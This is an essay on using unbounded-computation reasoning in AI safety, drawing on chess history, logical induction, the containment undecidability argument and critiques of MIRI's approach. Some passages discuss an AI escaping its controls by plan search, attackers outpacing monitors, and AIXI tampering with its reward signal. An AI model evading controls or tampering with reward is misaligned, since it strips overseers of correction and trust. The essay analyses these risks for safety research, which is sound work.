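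The basic argument holds when only the problem-solver gets more computing power. Any program that solves a problem on a small computer also solves it on a large one, so if no program works on the large computer, none works on the small one. But the argument fails if an opponent gets the extra power too, and in AI safety the opponent may be the system itself. For example, a cipher with a 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys, and an attacker who tests $10^{12}$ keys per second needs about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try them all immediately. Cryptographers who required security against that attacker first would need keys as long as their messages.

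Assuming unlimited computation can also remove the difficulty under study. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. The problem looks easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but that requires the successor to be smaller than the agent. He recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and adding it as a new requirement. Debate theory developed similarly. Obfuscated arguments work only because debaters have limited computation, and the later theorems include those limits.

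### Chess, from Poe to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares both use chess as their main example. In the 1830s, audiences paid to watch a chess-playing automaton called the Mechanical Turk. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while moves in chess do not.

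Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed how a machine could in principle play chess perfectly. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until every possible game has ended. Each game must end because the rules declare a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The program then works backwards from the results, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. This procedure for choosing moves is fixed in advance, even though the moves themselves are not.

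Shannon estimated that a 40-move chess game has about $10^{120}$ variations. He wrote that a machine examining one per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. That lower bound is correct but far below the roughly $3\times10^{106}$ years his figures give. Hsu (2025), in the lecture *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware is about $10^8$ times faster, which still leaves about $3\times10^{98}$ years.

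In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Exhaustive search gave such programs at least one important thing, a standard of correctness. Alpha–beta pruning, which Yudkowsky lists among the insights that came between Shannon and Deep Blue, skips a line of play once it finds a reply that makes the line worse than a move the program has already examined. It always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find, but nobody could state or prove this without first defining the full search. With 30 options at each of six half-moves, a full search evaluates 729 million final positions, while alpha–beta pruning can need as few as 54,000 if it happens to try the best moves first.

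But even ideal pruning would leave about $10^{60}$ positions in a complete game. A practical program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead, and exhaustive search doesn't show how to do that. Shannon took his estimates from chess players, who count a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1. Most of his paper is about such estimates and choosing which lines to follow. He calculated that a program searching every line three moves deep would take more than 16 minutes per move, and he expected it to play weakly.

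AlphaZero later learned its own estimates by playing against itself. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network that played at grandmaster level without search, although it learned from positions that Stockfish, a search program, had rated. So exhaustive search gave programmers a way to think about moves and replies and to check their shortcuts, but not the estimates that made programs strong.

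A practical approximation can also fail in ways that the ideal program can't. Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. If the program stops its search after taking the opponent's queen, it evaluates the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent is about to take the program's queen in return. A search to the end of the game never makes this mistake, so no analysis of perfect play would reveal it.

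Elsewhere in his *Southern Literary Messenger* essay, Poe made the opposite kind of error. He thought that if a machine could win one game, an extension of the same principle would let it win every game. The Turk sometimes lost, so he concluded that it wasn't a machine. Shannon calls this a clear non sequitur. Poe inferred what a real machine must do from what a machine could do in principle, without considering how much computation perfect play would take.

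### Reasoning that takes time

Logical induction is a better example of what unbounded analysis can achieve, because it is an idealised theory of reasoners who can't work everything out at once. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such reasoners. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, then $1+1=2$ logically implies it, because $1+1=2$ can't be true while the claim is false. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of $1+1=2$, without having calculated anything.

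Their alternative treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems. Let $T_i$ be what a trader buys and sells on day $i$, and let $\mathcal W_n$ be the set of assignments of true and false that are still consistent with the theorems proved by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings,

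$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge1,\ W\in\mathcal W_n\Big\},$$

have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a finite amount and can gain without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit.

Suppose a slow program outputs only even numbers, but the market keeps pricing "the $n$th output is even" at 50 cents. A trader can buy two shares for \$1, wait until the program has produced both outputs, collect \$2 and start again with the original dollar. It gains \$1 per round forever and never risks more than that dollar. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents, and the price has to approach \$1. By contrast, if no fast method predicts the digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

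Before this, philosophers and mathematicians had collected separate lists of properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many of these properties, including good calibration and accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs, follow from this single criterion. They also gave a computable algorithm that meets the criterion. In their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they write that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process".

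The 2016 paper makes a good criticism of weaker limit guarantees. A reasoner's beliefs could be consistent in the limit even if, until a program finishes, it is certain both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1. A logical inductor has to learn such patterns earlier. If a polynomial-time program can list a series of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, even if proving it takes $2^n$ days. At $n=60$, the proof would take about $3\times10^{15}$ years.

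This is still a limit result, because it doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm is "ultimately impractical". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days. Its prices could therefore be confident but badly wrong for the first $10^{30}$ days, much like the unsafe steps of the agent Long.

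Better mathematics can't fully remove this defect, because no program can calculate, for every sentence of arithmetic and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its final value. Such a program could also calculate the final probabilities to any desired accuracy. It could then go through all sentences in order and accept either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The accepted sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Gödel and Rosser proved impossible. Useful convergence rates may still exist for narrower sets of questions.

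Logical induction has clarified what it means to reason well with limited deduction, but it doesn't provide a safety margin for a particular system at a given time.

### Unsafe with unlimited power

Some people draw stronger conclusions from unsafe behaviour in the limit than from safe behaviour. They think that being safe only in the limit proves little, because a design may do great harm first, but that a design that would be unsafe with unlimited power should count as unsafe now. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, gives a similar summary of Yudkowsky's idea of advanced safety, in which a truly safe agent does what its programmer wants even though nothing would stop it from doing otherwise, so an agent that is harmless only because it is weak does not qualify.

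The two cases are mathematically symmetric. Whether the risk goes to 0 or to 1 as computation increases, it can take any value at the level of computation a developer uses. The asymmetry has some support from practice, because developers tend to add computation over time. This moves a design with an unsafe limit towards danger, whereas a design with a safe limit may go through a dangerous period before it becomes safe.

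Studying the limit can also reveal failures that don't require unlimited computing power. AIXI would tamper with its reward signal because it can predict that tampering would increase its reward. A much weaker agent could make the same prediction if it had a good enough model of its own computer.

The usual reply is that a finite system may never reach the level of capability at which it fails. Practical approximations of AIXI, for example, have so far been too weak to be dangerous. Suppose an agent can escape its controls only by searching $10^{50}$ plans, and its hardware allows $10^{20}$. If available computation grows fivefold each year, the agent stays harmless for about 43 years. That margin would be useful, but it depends on the estimate of $10^{50}$ being right.

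An estimate of the computation needed to find the best possible plan is hard to trust as a safety limit, because an agent trying to get around its controls doesn't need the best possible plan. In chess, perfect play by exhaustive search requires examining $10^{120}$ variations. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, or tens of billions in a three-minute move, and could win without playing perfectly.

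Anyone who relies on the reply therefore needs evidence that no method would work with fewer resources, not just an estimate of what one method needs. Cryptographers have this kind of evidence because experts have tried and failed for decades to break the standard ciphers. Nobody has comparable evidence that a highly capable AI system couldn't find a way around its controls. An unsafe limit is a good reason to ask how far away the danger is, but we can't work out the distance from the limit alone.

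### Undecidable for every program

Analysis without limits can also make safety look more hopeless than it is. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Suppose a program could read any other program and its input, and always correctly determine whether running it would harm people. For any program $T$, we could write a new program that first runs $T$ and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ finishes, so the harm-checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

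The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every program over unlimited time. Containment requires much less, since a checker may block any program it cannot verify as safe. A checker that blocks everything lets no harmful program through. The theorem implies only that a checker which stops every harmful program must also stop some harmless ones. Developers can also choose programs that are easy to check. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but people routinely prove that particular sorting programs do.

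A time limit changes the problem even more. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests the even numbers in order and does something harmful if it finds an exception. Nobody knows whether this program would ever do harm, because nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. But mathematicians have checked it up to $4\times10^{18}$, so at a billion even numbers per second, the program is certain to be harmless for its first 63 years.

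For a program without such structure, a checker may have to simulate the whole period, like the gatekeeper with an overhead of 2. The simulation has to include any people the program talks to. The checker also needs an exact definition of harm, which the undecidability proof assumes. These obstacles are serious, but they come from the amount of computation required and from missing definitions, and they would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

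### Work that looks useless in the limit

Some researchers who favour experiments on existing systems object that asymptotic reasoning leads people to dismiss useful work on safety measures that would fail against an infinitely powerful opponent. Engineers in other fields reduce risks without eliminating them. If the annual risk of a catastrophe falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of getting through a century without one rises from 90% to 99%. Over unlimited time, both risks lead to a catastrophe with probability 1, so the improvement disappears in the limit.

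They also object to taking only the attacker to the limit. As AI systems become better at evading controls, other systems may become better at monitoring them. If the attacker's ability doubles each year and the monitor's grows 2.2-fold, both increase without bound, but after ten years the ratio of the attacker's ability to the monitor's has fallen by more than 60%. Another complaint is that researchers get little feedback when they study a system that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky partly agrees, because nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes in it are more likely to survive.

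The best argument for analysis without resource limits is that a measured failure rate may change when a capable system is looking for failures. A failure rate of 0.01% on ordinary inputs could be close to 100% on inputs that an agent has chosen because they cause failures. Thinking about an extremely capable system helps identify safety measures that work only as long as nobody searches hard for a way around them.

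Soares gives an example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the resulting circuits had no oscillator of its own, but used the tracks on the board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested the circuits only in a simulation without radio waves, they would never have discovered this. Soares concludes that tests are essential but not sufficient.

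The example supports the experimenters too, because Bird and Layzell discovered the trick by building the circuit. A theorist could have predicted that a powerful search will use whatever its surroundings offer, but probably wouldn't have thought of a radio. The critics accept that imagining an all-powerful system can be useful, but they object to making it the basis of every research programme. Soares describes MIRI's work as addressing only one part of the problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort each approach should get.

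The historical record is less clear than Soares suggests. He argues that theory has often preceded practice by decades, citing Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess. But he lists only successes, with no theories that turned out to be useless. Practice has also preceded theory, as when engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of their efficiency in 1824. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suggested that if a problem seems impossible even with unlimited computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong. That may be true of the diamond problem, which looks hard partly because Soares assumes that the system must find carbon atoms by inspecting its own world model.

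In its version of the post, MIRI predicted that its work would be useful however the first intelligent machines were built. Its leaders have since become more pessimistic. According to a footnote that a commenter quotes under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Their view applies to all technical alignment work, not to unbounded analysis in particular.
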